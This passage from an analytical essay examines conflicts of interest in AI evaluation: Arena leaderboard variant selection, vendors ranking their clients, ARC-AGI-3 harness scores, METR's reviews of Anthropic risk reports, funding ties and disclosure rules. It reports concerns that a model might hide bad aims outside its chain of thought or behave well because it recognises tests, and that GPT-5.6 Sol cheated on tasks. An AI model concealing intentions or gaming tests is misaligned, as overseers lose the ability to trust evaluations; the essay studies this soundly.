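| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was statistical noise. This is true but doesn't answer the criticism, because a lab that can choose between two noisy scores will choose the higher one. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

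The two sides disagreed more about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues estimate from a simulation that testing 10 variants adds about 100 points to the best score, but elsewhere they estimate about 50 points for 20 variants. Arena said they had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and it estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The simple formula gives 14 points in that case, so Arena's figure is much more plausible for variants of equal quality. But even a small gain can change a ranking when several models have close scores.

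#### When the advantage is smaller

More votes reduce the noise, and votes cast after the lab has chosen a variant dilute the effect of luck in the earlier votes. If the chosen variant has 1,000 private votes and an expected excess of 22 points, another 2,000 votes reduce the excess to about 7 points. If the organisers discard the private votes, the excess disappears. At the time of the study, though, Arena listed a model once it had 2,000 votes, including votes from private testing. For the best of 27 equally good variants, the expected excess would then be about 16 points on the day of the listing, when the score attracts the most attention.

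The advantage is also smaller if the variants' scores share some of their noise. A month with many programming questions might raise all 27 scores, but that would not increase the gain from picking the highest. If half of the noise variance is shared, the advantage falls from 22 points to about 16.

The variants usually differ in quality too, so the lab's choice partly reflects real differences between them. If their true ratings vary as much as the noise does, the top scorer of 27 variants should score about 31 points above the average variant after 1,000 votes each. Half of that lead is luck, and half is a real difference in how much visitors like the model. This supports Arena's claim that private trials help labs find their best models. But a competitor with only one entry gets no such lead from either source, and the model that visitors like best may be the one with the most pleasing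 style.

Nobody outside Arena and Meta can calculate how much luck contributed to Llama 4's position, because the scores of the other variants are private.

#### Arena's new rules

Arena denied giving large labs special treatment. It said its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as Arena had capacity to test. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. It also said it published only the score of the model a lab released, so a lab could not simply report its highest score. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, thought this did not address the main problem, which is that the lab can see all the scores before deciding which model to release.

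LMArena, as the site was then called, adopted some of the critics' proposals in its September 2025 policy. Under the policy, if the site has tested a model privately, it marks the model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after its release. The site also states publicly that all developers may test several variants, and it keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 models had all but stopped appearing in battles, though the organisers had officially listed only 47 as retired.

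The policy omits the paper's two strongest proposals, which were to publish every private score and to limit the number of variants, for instance to three at a time. A lab can still withdraw a model during testing and still receives conversation data from the tests. The new rules address most of the luck in the final score, but labs can still use Arena's visitors to choose and improve their models.

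Since the study, Arena has also become a company whose customers include labs it ranks. A large customer might expect prompt testing and many private trials. Equal access for all developers is a good rule against favouritism, but Arena decides whose models to test first when capacity is short. There is no evidence that payments have altered its rankings.

### Firms that sell training data and rank models

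Some companies sell labs the data they use to train models and then rank the finished models. Bansal and Maini's *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* takes Scale AI as its main example. Scale AI's customers included OpenAI and Cohere, and it also ran SEAL, a leaderboard with secret questions and expert judges. Keeping the questions secret is sensible because labs can't train on them, but outsiders also can't check whether they suit the firm's clients. The firm has a reason to choose questions that do, since a client's high score advertises its data. The paper presents this as a risk and doesn't claim that Scale AI did it.

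Bansal and Maini also argue that a firm can favour its clients without meaning to. If the same people write example answers for training and later judge the models, they may prefer the models that learned to write like them. The researchers simulated this with the AI models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of two firms' staff. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one new model on each set. GPT-4o and Claude then judged both new models on 805 questions.

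GPT-4o chose the model trained on its own answers over the one trained on Claude's by 407 votes to 396. Claude chose the Claude-trained model by 489 to 314. The Claude-trained model may have been slightly better, since it won about 55% of all the votes, but its share was 49% with GPT-4o as the judge and 61% with Claude. Converted into leaderboard ratings, those shares put it 7 points behind the other model with GPT-4o as the judge and 81 points ahead with Claude.

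The bias would probably be weaker with human staff, unless the firm gives them all the same detailed guide to what a good answer looks like. In the simulation, a single writer with consistent habits produced all the training answers and then judged the results, while a real firm employs many people whose tastes vary.

A firm could reduce this bias by using different people for the two jobs. Bansal and Maini also suggest that the firm set up an internal barrier between the two businesses, like those in finance, and publicly disclose its financial ties to the labs. A barrier can stop the leaderboard's questions from reaching the staff who sell training data, but readers would still need the disclosure because the owner would still have an interest in seeing clients do well.

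### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

An evaluator can also make a model look better by choosing which score to headline, even if it ran every test correctly. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs a series of reasoning tests, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can fully solve. The model scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard setup and 99.9% on a second one, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

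The two setups used different harnesses, the software that passes information to a model during a test and carries out its actions. The first used ARC Prize's standard harness, which is not tailored to any company's models. The second used features that OpenAI designed for context management, which means deciding what information the model keeps available during a long task.

A customer who plans to use Astra with OpenAI's own software may care more about the 99.9% score. Someone comparing Astra with a competitor's model needs the 62.7% score, because the higher one includes help from OpenAI's software that the competitor's model did not have. ARC Prize treats the lower score as the like-for-like figure. OpenAI said that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", which fits only the higher score.

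ARC Prize published both scores on the same day and explained the difference, so this was not a hidden favour. But an evaluator that wanted to please OpenAI could have put 99.9% in the headline and 62.7% in a footnote, and both numbers would have been correct. To guard against this, an evaluator can announce which setup will produce its main score before it tests any models. If it also reports results obtained with a company's own software, it can offer every other company the same option and label those results separately.

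## Whether money and favours change findings

ARC Prize could have done OpenAI a favour just by changing the order of two correct scores, but such an opportunity isn't evidence that any evaluator takes it. Showing that ties to labs change findings requires comparing what evaluators with ties report to what they, or others, would have reported without those ties.

### What would show a bias

The most direct test would be to give the same model to several evaluators, some with ties to the lab that made it and some without, and compare their verdicts. All of them would need the same access. Otherwise the evaluators with ties might find more faults because they saw more, which could hide a tendency to be lenient. Ideally, researchers would assign the evaluators at random, as a team did with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

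Researchers could also compare one evaluator's findings before and after it formed a tie with a lab. Suppose Fairlight, the invented charity, reports a serious fault in 40% of its evaluations before it accepts free tokens from the labs and in 25% afterwards. Fairlight may have become lenient, or the models may have improved. If the rate for evaluators that received no free tokens fell from 42% to 37% over the same period, general improvement would account for about 5 of the 15 points, and the gift might explain the other 10.

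Comparing an evaluator's reports on different labs is less informative. If METR's reports on the Chinese models it tested without company involvement were harsher than its other reports, the cause could be the lack of a partnership, the models themselves or METR's poorer access to them.

Neither Epoch AI's comparison of FrontierMath scores nor Bansal and Maini's simulation with AI judges shows whether an evaluator softens its conclusions because it fears losing access, though both come close to testing this.

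### METR's verdicts on Anthropic's risk reports

METR has published five reviews of what Anthropic says about the risks of its own models, while depending on the company for access. If METR wrote only what Anthropic wanted, the reviews should contain little that the company would dislike.

The first concerned sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low, though not negligible, for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed, finding no problem severe enough to reject that conclusion. Of the 16 claims it graded, METR agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two. Its main objection was that the model might have learned to conceal bad aims by habit, without writing them down in its chain of thought, and that Anthropic's tests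 might then have missed them.

The way METR reached this verdict is better evidence of its independence than the verdict itself. Anthropic at first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out. METR asked for details, which an evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic would have had no reason to do. Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

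METR had less success checking some of Anthropic's other answers. To look for misrepresentation, it had asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's replies to METR's questionnaire. By the time of publication it had interviewed one, whose account did not differ substantially. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into the newer models.

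In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though this time it was more critical of the argument. It considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It was also concerned that the model might have behaved well in Anthropic's tests because it recognised them as tests, and it pointed to some minor misbehaviour that those tests had not caught. METR said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

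#### The May 2026 review

The most critical verdict came in May, on a different section of Anthropic's risk reporting. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion.

Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its own staff used the model. METR thought the results were weak evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. METR had found in earlier research that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially, and so add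 to the danger, before it could do all of the work.

METR accepted the conclusion in Anthropic's report that the risk from automated R&D was very low, but it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It relied on evidence that had emerged since Opus 4.6's release, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Anthropic then planned changes to its report. METR updated its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* to account for those changes and still found the report's support for the conclusion inadequate.

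METR pointed out a counting error, rejected Anthropic's main line of evidence and kept its verdict after seeing the planned corrections. This is strong evidence that METR does not write whatever Anthropic wants.

#### The autumn 2026 reviews

Anthropic's next risk report came out in August and covered the period to July 15. The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

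METR reviewed that section in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

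In November METR reviewed the section on automated research with much better access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a level of ability the company had chosen as a signal of danger ahead. Readers learned of this about 16 weeks after July 15.

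A related METR study, published the same day, concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. It is unclear whether the company disliked this result. The finding was awkward because its chief executive had called for the industry to slow down while METR was still working on the study. But the company was also preparing to list on the stock market, and investors may welcome rapid progress. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

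### The criticism readers can't see

These reviews are only partial evidence, because readers can't see any criticism METR may have dropped. Suppose Fairlight finds 12 significant faults in a lab's safety report and leaves out the three that would embarrass the lab most. Its review still lists nine faults and looks severe, and it is the same review Fairlight would have published if it had found only those nine.

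METR has admitted to a mild form of this in another project, the Frontier Risk Report, where it left out some unflattering claims that it considered weak and marginal. Its reviews of Anthropic could contain similar omissions. Nothing published suggests that they do, but readers could hardly detect such omissions from a published review.

Changes between drafts are also hard to interpret. An earlier version of the October 2025 review raised 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version raised 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR says that Anthropic had dealt with many of its points by then, and that some of the final issues were new. That is how a review should work, but lobbying by Anthropic could also have reduced the numbers. METR says that Anthropic's check of the report before publication didn't change the report's conclusions or tone. But that check came after two months of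 discussion, when most of the persuasion, good or bad, would have taken place.

METR has also agreed with Anthropic's overall assessment of the risk all five times, while criticising the evidence and reasoning behind it. The simplest explanation is that the risk was low. Opus 4.6 did not cause a catastrophe, and METR gave reasons for its agreement that did not depend on Anthropic's word. But the overall assessment matters most to a lab, so an evaluator would feel the most pressure to agree with it. The five agreements are therefore weak evidence of what METR would write if it thought a model was too dangerous to use.

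Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's November study of the company's pace of development, for which METR's researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. This is a serious reason, but the redactions leave readers unable to tell whether the evidence supports a doubling, a smaller increase or a larger one. They also frustrated critics who already doubted that METR could act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

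Testimony from people inside the evaluators could fill some of these gaps. One critic of the field says unnamed insiders told him they could not publicly criticise the labs without losing access to the models. The claim is second-hand and doesn't identify the organisations, so it is weak evidence. Sworn evidence, or emails in which a lab makes access depend on the content of a report, would be much stronger.

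### Three estimates for one model

An evaluator can favour a lab without suppressing anything if its data support several answers. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, its estimate of the model's time horizon varied widely depending on how it counted the attempts in which the model had cheated.

Suppose Fairlight gives a model 100 attempts at tasks that take a skilled person 50 hours. It solves the task honestly in 30 attempts, reaches the right answer by cheating in 30 and fails in 40. The table shows how the success rate changes with the counting rule, next to METR's actual estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

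| How the evaluator counts cheating | Success rate in the Fairlight example | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 30 of 100, or 30% | 11.3 hours |
| Not at all (attempt discarded) | 30 of 70, or 43% | About 71 hours |
| As success | 60 of 100, or 60% | Over 270 hours |

In the example, the model's success rate on 50-hour tasks passes 50% only if cheating counts as success, so the tasks are otherwise outside its time horizon.

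Each rule has some merit. Counting cheating as failure makes sense because a customer who wants working software has no use for a copied answer. But a model that finds a hidden answer has shown some skill, and it might have solved the task honestly if it couldn't cheat. Discarding the attempts, though seemingly neutral, overstates the model's ability if it cheats mostly on tasks it can't do.

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a gap that would represent about 18 months of progress if time horizons doubled every four months. An evaluator could therefore make a model look ordinary or far ahead of its time without falsifying any results.

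It isn't clear which estimate a lenient evaluator would choose. A lab that wants to show its model is safe to release would prefer 11.3 hours, but it might prefer 270 hours in an advertisement. Anyone looking for bias in AI evaluations would first have to work out what the lab wanted from each evaluation.

METR protected its readers by publishing all three estimates. If it had published only one, readers would have had to trust its reasons for choosing the rule behind it, and a lab could have privately pressed for a different rule. Readers who disagree with METR about cheating can use the estimate that fits their own view. They can also see that a small change in method changes the result enormously, which is a reason not to rely on any of them.

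METR decided which attempts counted as cheating, and readers can't inspect the records to see how they would have sorted the doubtful ones. The scope for such judgements may be growing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

### What medicine has measured

Medicine has far more data on this question, because companies and public bodies have both paid for thousands of studies of drugs and medical devices. Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) for Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical research. They included 75 papers that each compared studies sponsored by the manufacturer with studies that had other sponsors.

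Sponsored studies reported favourable results on whether the product worked 1.27 times as often as independent studies (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37, from 25 papers). They reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51, from 29 papers). If half of the independent studies favoured a product, these ratios would imply that about 64% of the sponsored studies had favourable results and 67% had favourable conclusions. The data on harmful side effects were too limited to show a difference in either direction.

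Sloppy methods don't explain the gap. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on the standard checks, such as whether researchers had assigned patients to treatments properly, and did better on blinding (keeping people unaware of who receives which treatment). But their conclusions matched their results less often than in independent studies. Lundh and colleagues concluded that there is an industry bias that the standard checks don't detect. They suggested that sponsors can influence a study through the choice of question and comparison, for instance by testing a new drug against a poor dose of an old one. Sponsors can also affect the analysis, the decision to publish and the wording of the conclusions.

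Part of the difference may arise because companies pay for trials of products they already expect to succeed. If so, the ratios overstate the effect of the money itself.

#### What carries over to AI

Honest staff and sound methods don't rule out bias in AI evaluation, because much of it can enter before testing starts or after it ends. Labs choose the model version, the testing period and often the questions, much as a drug company chooses what its drug is tested against. Bias can also enter when evaluators describe uncertain results. Readers can compare an evaluator's summary with its detailed results to check for the mismatch that Lundh and colleagues found. METR's May review passes this check because its summary states plainly that the evidence was inadequate.

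The size of the funding effect in drug trials doesn't carry over to AI evaluation. A drug company often designs the trial, owns the data and employs some of the authors. METR takes no fee from labs and writes its own reports, so its bias could well be smaller. But medicine has safeguards that AI evaluation lacks. Researchers register trials in advance, and independent groups can repeat a study once a drug is on sale. No outsider can repeat a test on an unreleased model without the lab's permission, so bias in AI evaluation could go unnoticed for longer.

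A similar statistical study of AI evaluators would also need more evaluations than exist. Suppose that ties to a lab raised the share of favourable verdicts from 50% to 63.5%, the same ratio as for drug results. The number of evaluations a study would need in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

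If 50% of evaluations without company involvement and 63.5% of those with it favoured the company, a study would need about 207 evaluations in each group to detect the difference with 80% power at the 5% significance level. METR's list includes only three evaluations without company involvement, so a bias as large as the one in medicine could exist among AI evaluators for many years before the statistics revealed it. Experiments would be quicker. For example, researchers could give evaluators identical test records and tell only some of them that the lab supplies their tokens.

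### Which questions evaluators ask, and who has to prove what

Some critics think that dependence on labs determines which questions evaluators ask, and that a search for softened verdicts misses this larger problem.

Anthropic's August risk report is an example. METR reviewed the sections on misalignment and on automated research, and its list of publications up to early November shows no review of any other section. But The Next Web thought the most serious disclosure was in the section on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had run 133 million chats with contractors without the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. METR's choice has an innocent explanation, since it specialises in autonomous AI, not biology, and Anthropic did not hide the lapse. But a reader who knew only that METR had reviewed the report might assume that outsiders had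 examined all of it.

The same critics, some of whom campaign for a ban on superintelligence, also object to who bears the burden of proof. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction and disagree widely about how likely that is. The critics argue that labs should therefore have to show that their work is safe before they continue. Evaluators instead let development go ahead unless someone demonstrates a danger. This suits the labs, because a test that finds nothing counts in their favour even though evaluators admit they can't certify a model as safe. The critics add that evaluation takes money and talent that could have gone into campaigning for binding laws, and that without such laws a bad result doesn't oblige a lab to do anything.

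Defenders of evaluation reasonably reply that some laws do exist, including the EU's AI Act and state laws in California and New York, and that legislators can demand outside testing more easily if competent testers are already at work. Similarly, the United States didn't require drug makers to prove that their products worked until 1962, after a disaster had caused a public outcry and decades of weaker rules had made that requirement easier to introduce. On this view, the burden of proof was on the public before evaluators began their work, because companies may generally do what no law forbids, and the evidence evaluators gather can help to shift it.

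METR's reviews support both sides. In May METR applied the standard the critics want, asking whether Anthropic had proved its case, and concluded that it had not. But Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 months earlier, and METR's agreement in both March and May relied partly on nothing terrible having happened since, so the public had in effect been part of the test. If the model had been dangerous, that evidence would have come too late to help. METR also had no power to make Anthropic wait for a better argument.

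## Conflict-of-interest rules and disclosure

It may take many years of evaluations before statistics can show whether ties to labs bias the findings. Until then, an evaluator can avoid a conflict of interest, limit its effects or disclose it to readers. Universities have long made similar choices. MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* requires researchers to give up some outside interests but often lets them keep others, provided they disclose them fully and promptly so that the university can manage the risk. Most AI evaluators have no such body overseeing them, so they write their own rules and judge whether they have followed them.

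### The written rules

In the policy summary on its website, METR promises to mitigate conflicts where possible and to disclose any that remain in the relevant report. According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, the full policy also states that METR has never received payment for assessments that identify a company, and that it "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders".

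Apollo Research refuses payment that depends on the outcome of an evaluation, and it takes no grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It turns down work that would misrepresent its research, and it removes anyone with a financial interest in a lab from evaluations of that lab.

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so its staff must follow the general rules for British civil servants. The Civil Service Code forbids officials to accept gifts or other benefits that might reasonably be seen to compromise their judgement. The Civil Service Management Code requires them to declare relevant business interests and shareholdings, including those of close family, and some need permission to take an outside job for up to two years after they leave. These rules don't specify whether free tokens count as a benefit.

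Epoch AI, which makes benchmarks, manages conflicts of interest largely through disclosure. It lists its donors and its projects with labs, and has promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks. These commitments cover the organisation's own dealings, but not its staff's shares or family ties.

The AI news outlet Transformer is a useful comparison. It gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, the foundation that also supports Epoch AI. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* sets limits so specific that an outsider could often tell whether a reporter had broken them.

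| | METR | Apollo Research | British civil service | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money from labs | Refused, including payment for risk assessments | Market-rate fees, but no other grants or investments from labs it assesses | The AI Security Institute runs on public money | No payment for coverage, and currently no advertising or sponsorship |
| Gifts | Accepts free tokens for evaluations, research and engineering | Tokens not mentioned | None that might seem to compromise judgement | Nothing worth more than about $50 |
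| Shares | Not in summary | Anyone with a financial interest steps aside | Officials declare relevant holdings | No individual stocks in companies it covers and no AI funds, but broad index funds allowed |
| Past and future jobs | Not in summary | Not in summary | Some need permission for a new job | Not mentioned |
| Close personal ties | Not in summary | Not in summary | Declarations include close family's interests | A reporter whose spouse works for an AI company can't cover that company directly |
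| What readers learn | Any conflict METR has not mitigated | Not in summary | Declarations go to the department | Conflicts in articles on the wider industry or on competitors, but not friendships |

The columns for METR and Apollo cover only their public summaries, and their full policies may go further.

The two evaluators have almost opposite rules on support from labs. METR accepts tokens for general use but refuses fees, while Apollo charges fees but refuses unrelated grants, which may include free tokens if Apollo reads its rule broadly. A fee pays for a particular piece of work and ends with it, while free tokens for general research can end up covering part of an organisation's daily running costs. But Apollo needs fees to pay salaries, so losing a lab as a customer could hurt it more than losing some tokens would hurt METR.

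Apollo's rule on financial interests is clearer than METR's promise to mitigate conflicts "where possible", because it specifies what happens to the person concerned. Labs may also set conditions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess.

A promise to disclose conflicts can clash with a duty of confidentiality. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a policy that covers funding and relationships with labs as well as secrets about models. Some of this information is public, but METR restricts the rest to varying degrees. An evaluator could therefore have promised a lab to keep secret a fact that it should disclose to readers. This happened to Epoch AI, whose contract stopped it from naming OpenAI as the sponsor of FrontierMath. Evaluators can best prevent this before signing, by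 insisting on the right to reveal who supports them and on what terms.

### Who pays for METR

METR's first large grant came through The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. Its other supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Some money comes through pooled funds, such as Longview Philanthropy's, or on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. METR also lists the AI Security Institute, a public body, as a supporter, and the European AI Office pays METR for advice on loss-of-control risks.

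Protos doubled the $71 million in commitments that METR raised in the six months to August 2026 to get an annual figure of $142 million. That figure is a poor guide to METR's budget, partly because METR may not raise as much in the next six months.

METR lists its donors but not how much each gave, so readers can't tell whether a given foundation supplies 2% of the money or 40%. The share matters because an evaluator risks much less by offending a small donor than a large one.

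METR cannot accept donations "made by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies. Without the phrase "at the direction of", an employee might put shares into a charitable fund, which would legally own the money, and then recommend that the fund give it to METR. In its wording of the ban, METR doesn't mention former employees or outside investors, who may also own valuable shares in a lab.

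### The dispute over METR's ties

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested METR as an example of an evaluator that could work inside AI companies. This drew attention to METR's connections. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, publicly questioned its ties to people and investors linked to Anthropic, according to the Argentine news site El Destape. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives also thought existing evaluators were too close to the leading companies.

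#### Shared staff

METR employs people who used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and one Anthropic employee had joined METR shortly before the dispute. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Christiano is a former OpenAI employee who led the Alignment Research Center, where METR began.

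METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier labs, and a spokesperson said that Christiano had joined the board after the investigation ended. The timing matters because it means the investigator was not judging a company her husband was helping to oversee. A complete disclosure would also give the date when he and OpenAI first discussed the appointment. If METR applied Transformer's rule on spouses, she could not investigate OpenAI again while he held the post.

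In one report, METR acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it worked in a research centre that also housed some lab staff. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, praised this candour but thought it understated the conflict. Gyges argued that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to step aside, and that the same concern would extend to the managers who control the accountant's career.

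The comparison with accountants is fair as a standard for a profession that wants the public's trust, but it doesn't show that any METR finding was wrong. Gyges also suggested that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. That would cost little compared with $71 million, and someone other than METR would then decide which ties were serious.

#### Shared funders

The argument about money rests on links between Anthropic, Coefficient Giving and outside evaluators. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved a stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, according to a Forbes report cited by Protos. Their foundation, Good Ventures, is the founding partner of Coefficient Giving, though the two are legally separate. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, funded the Alignment Research Center. METR's latest funding includes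 $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and Gyges reports that Coefficient had funded that programme. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

The writer Kevin Bass made a broader accusation in a post that drew nearly 5 million views. He claimed that alarming stories about AI raised the value of Moskovitz's Anthropic shares, which helped pay for METR and its suspiciously positive reviews. Protos reported the claim without checking whether it was true. Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in the foundation and brought him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, wrote that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation.

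Moskovitz's answer deals with private gain, but a foundation can also want its investments to grow so that it can give away more. Forbes put the donated stake at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth up to $7.7 billion at the company's $965 billion valuation. If a damaging report took 1% off Anthropic's value, the foundation could lose about $77 million, more than METR raised in six months.

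For the foundation's loss to soften a METR report, the foundation would have to care more about its shares than about its stated concern with AI risk, Coefficient would have to pass that preference to RAND, and RAND would have to pass it to METR. No published evidence shows this happening. Gyges suspects that Coefficient gave RAND the money on the understanding that METR would receive it, but acknowledges having no proof. The $10 million is about 14% of the recent commitments, so METR could probably survive without it.

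METR's hopes for future grants may matter more. Several well-known staff members once held prominent roles at Coefficient, and METR could reasonably expect to apply to similar foundations again. The effect on its reports is hard to predict, because a foundation that worries about AI and benefits from Anthropic's growth might welcome a harsh report or regret it. METR could help readers judge this by publishing how much each large donor gave and whether that donor has a substantial investment in a lab.

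### Why evaluators hire from labs

An evaluator needs people who can draw out a model's best performance, spot cheating in long records and understand how training shapes behaviour. Few people have had much practice, because few organisations outside the labs have the computers or unreleased models needed to get it. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that lab employees are well suited to evaluating models. Governments recruit from the same community. Geoffrey Irving, for example, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before the AI Security Institute hired him as its chief scientist.

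This explains why the ties exist, but it doesn't show whether they bias anyone's judgement. An unavoidable conflict can distort an evaluator's findings as much as one it accepted carelessly. But former employees are not necessarily loyal to the lab they left. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, left OpenAI in 2022 after three years, partly because she thought a neutral organisation should develop evaluations. She told Time magazine that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees (*Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*).

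An evaluator who is hard on a former employer may be lenient towards its competitors. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, so someone who left OpenAI over safety might sympathise with Anthropic. A disclosure that lists only the evaluator's previous job would not reveal that sympathy.

Rules can do more about interests that continue after someone changes jobs, such as shares in the lab, a partner who works there or talks about returning. But strict rules can leave a small evaluator without enough staff. Suppose Fairlight, the invented charity from earlier sections, has 12 people who can test advanced models and wants to assess an invented lab called Northgate. Three of the 12 worked at Northgate within the past two years, a fourth holds shares in it and a fifth has a partner who works there. If all five step aside, seven remain, which is probably enough. If Fairlight also excludes five others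 who have friends at Northgate, only two remain.

Transformer avoids this problem by not requiring reporters to disclose friendships. That is too lax for an evaluator whose staff share offices with people from the labs, but excluding everyone with a friend there would be impractical. Fairlight could exclude anyone who owns Northgate shares or has a partner who works there, keep recent Northgate employees out of the lead role, and tell readers how many of the team have close friends at the company. It could also require staff to report job talks with a lab and stop assessing that lab while the talks continue.

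### What a useful disclosure contains

METR acknowledges that it receives free tokens but does not state their value, so readers cannot tell from the disclosure how much it stands to lose.

The disclosure should state the kind of support and its approximate value. List prices are good enough for estimating the value, and a comparison with the evaluator's total spending also helps.

A disclosure should also explain what the support is for. If tokens for testing the lab's own model and tokens for everyday programming are both listed as "research access", readers can't tell them apart. Readers need to know who can end the support and how quickly.

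The same statement should cover publication rights, including whether the lab could block the report or only redact it. In October 2026, METR proposed that developers allow transparency about access limits and redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The disclosure should also describe any personal interests that the evaluator has not removed, and what the people who hold them did on the project. It can usually do this without naming them.

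Fairlight's disclosure might read as follows:

> Northgate gives Fairlight free use of its models. At list prices, our use in 2026 would have cost about $2.8 million; our cash spending that year was $20 million. About $25,000 of this use was for the tests in this report, and the rest was for general research and engineering. Northgate can end this support at 30 days' notice without giving a reason. We have enough money to pay for the same use for six months, but we could not replace early access to Northgate's models. Northgate read a draft of this report, with the right to remove trade secrets but not to change our conclusions. It removed one passage, which we have marked. One of the five authors worked at Northgate until 2024 and still owns shares in the company. She ran the software tests but took no part in writing the conclusions. Another author's sister works in Northgate's sales department.

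This disclosure takes less than a page and reveals no trade secrets. It also gives readers grounds for criticism. Apollo's rule would have kept the author who owns shares out of the evaluation altogether, so a reader may reasonably ask why Fairlight let her run the tests.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosing a conflict of interest can have a perverse effect on the person who discloses it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a 2005 paper by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, reports an experiment in which some participants guessed how much money was in several jars of coins after seeing them briefly from a distance. Other participants acted as advisers and each gave a guesser a suggested value. The advisers could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30.

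The researchers paid the guessers for accuracy. They also paid one group of advisers for the accuracy of the guesses, so those advisers had no conflict. They paid the other advisers more when the guess was higher, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. They told only some of the guessers about this incentive. The table gives the average results, rounded to the nearest ten cents.

| How the researchers paid the adviser | Adviser's suggestion | Guesser's estimate |
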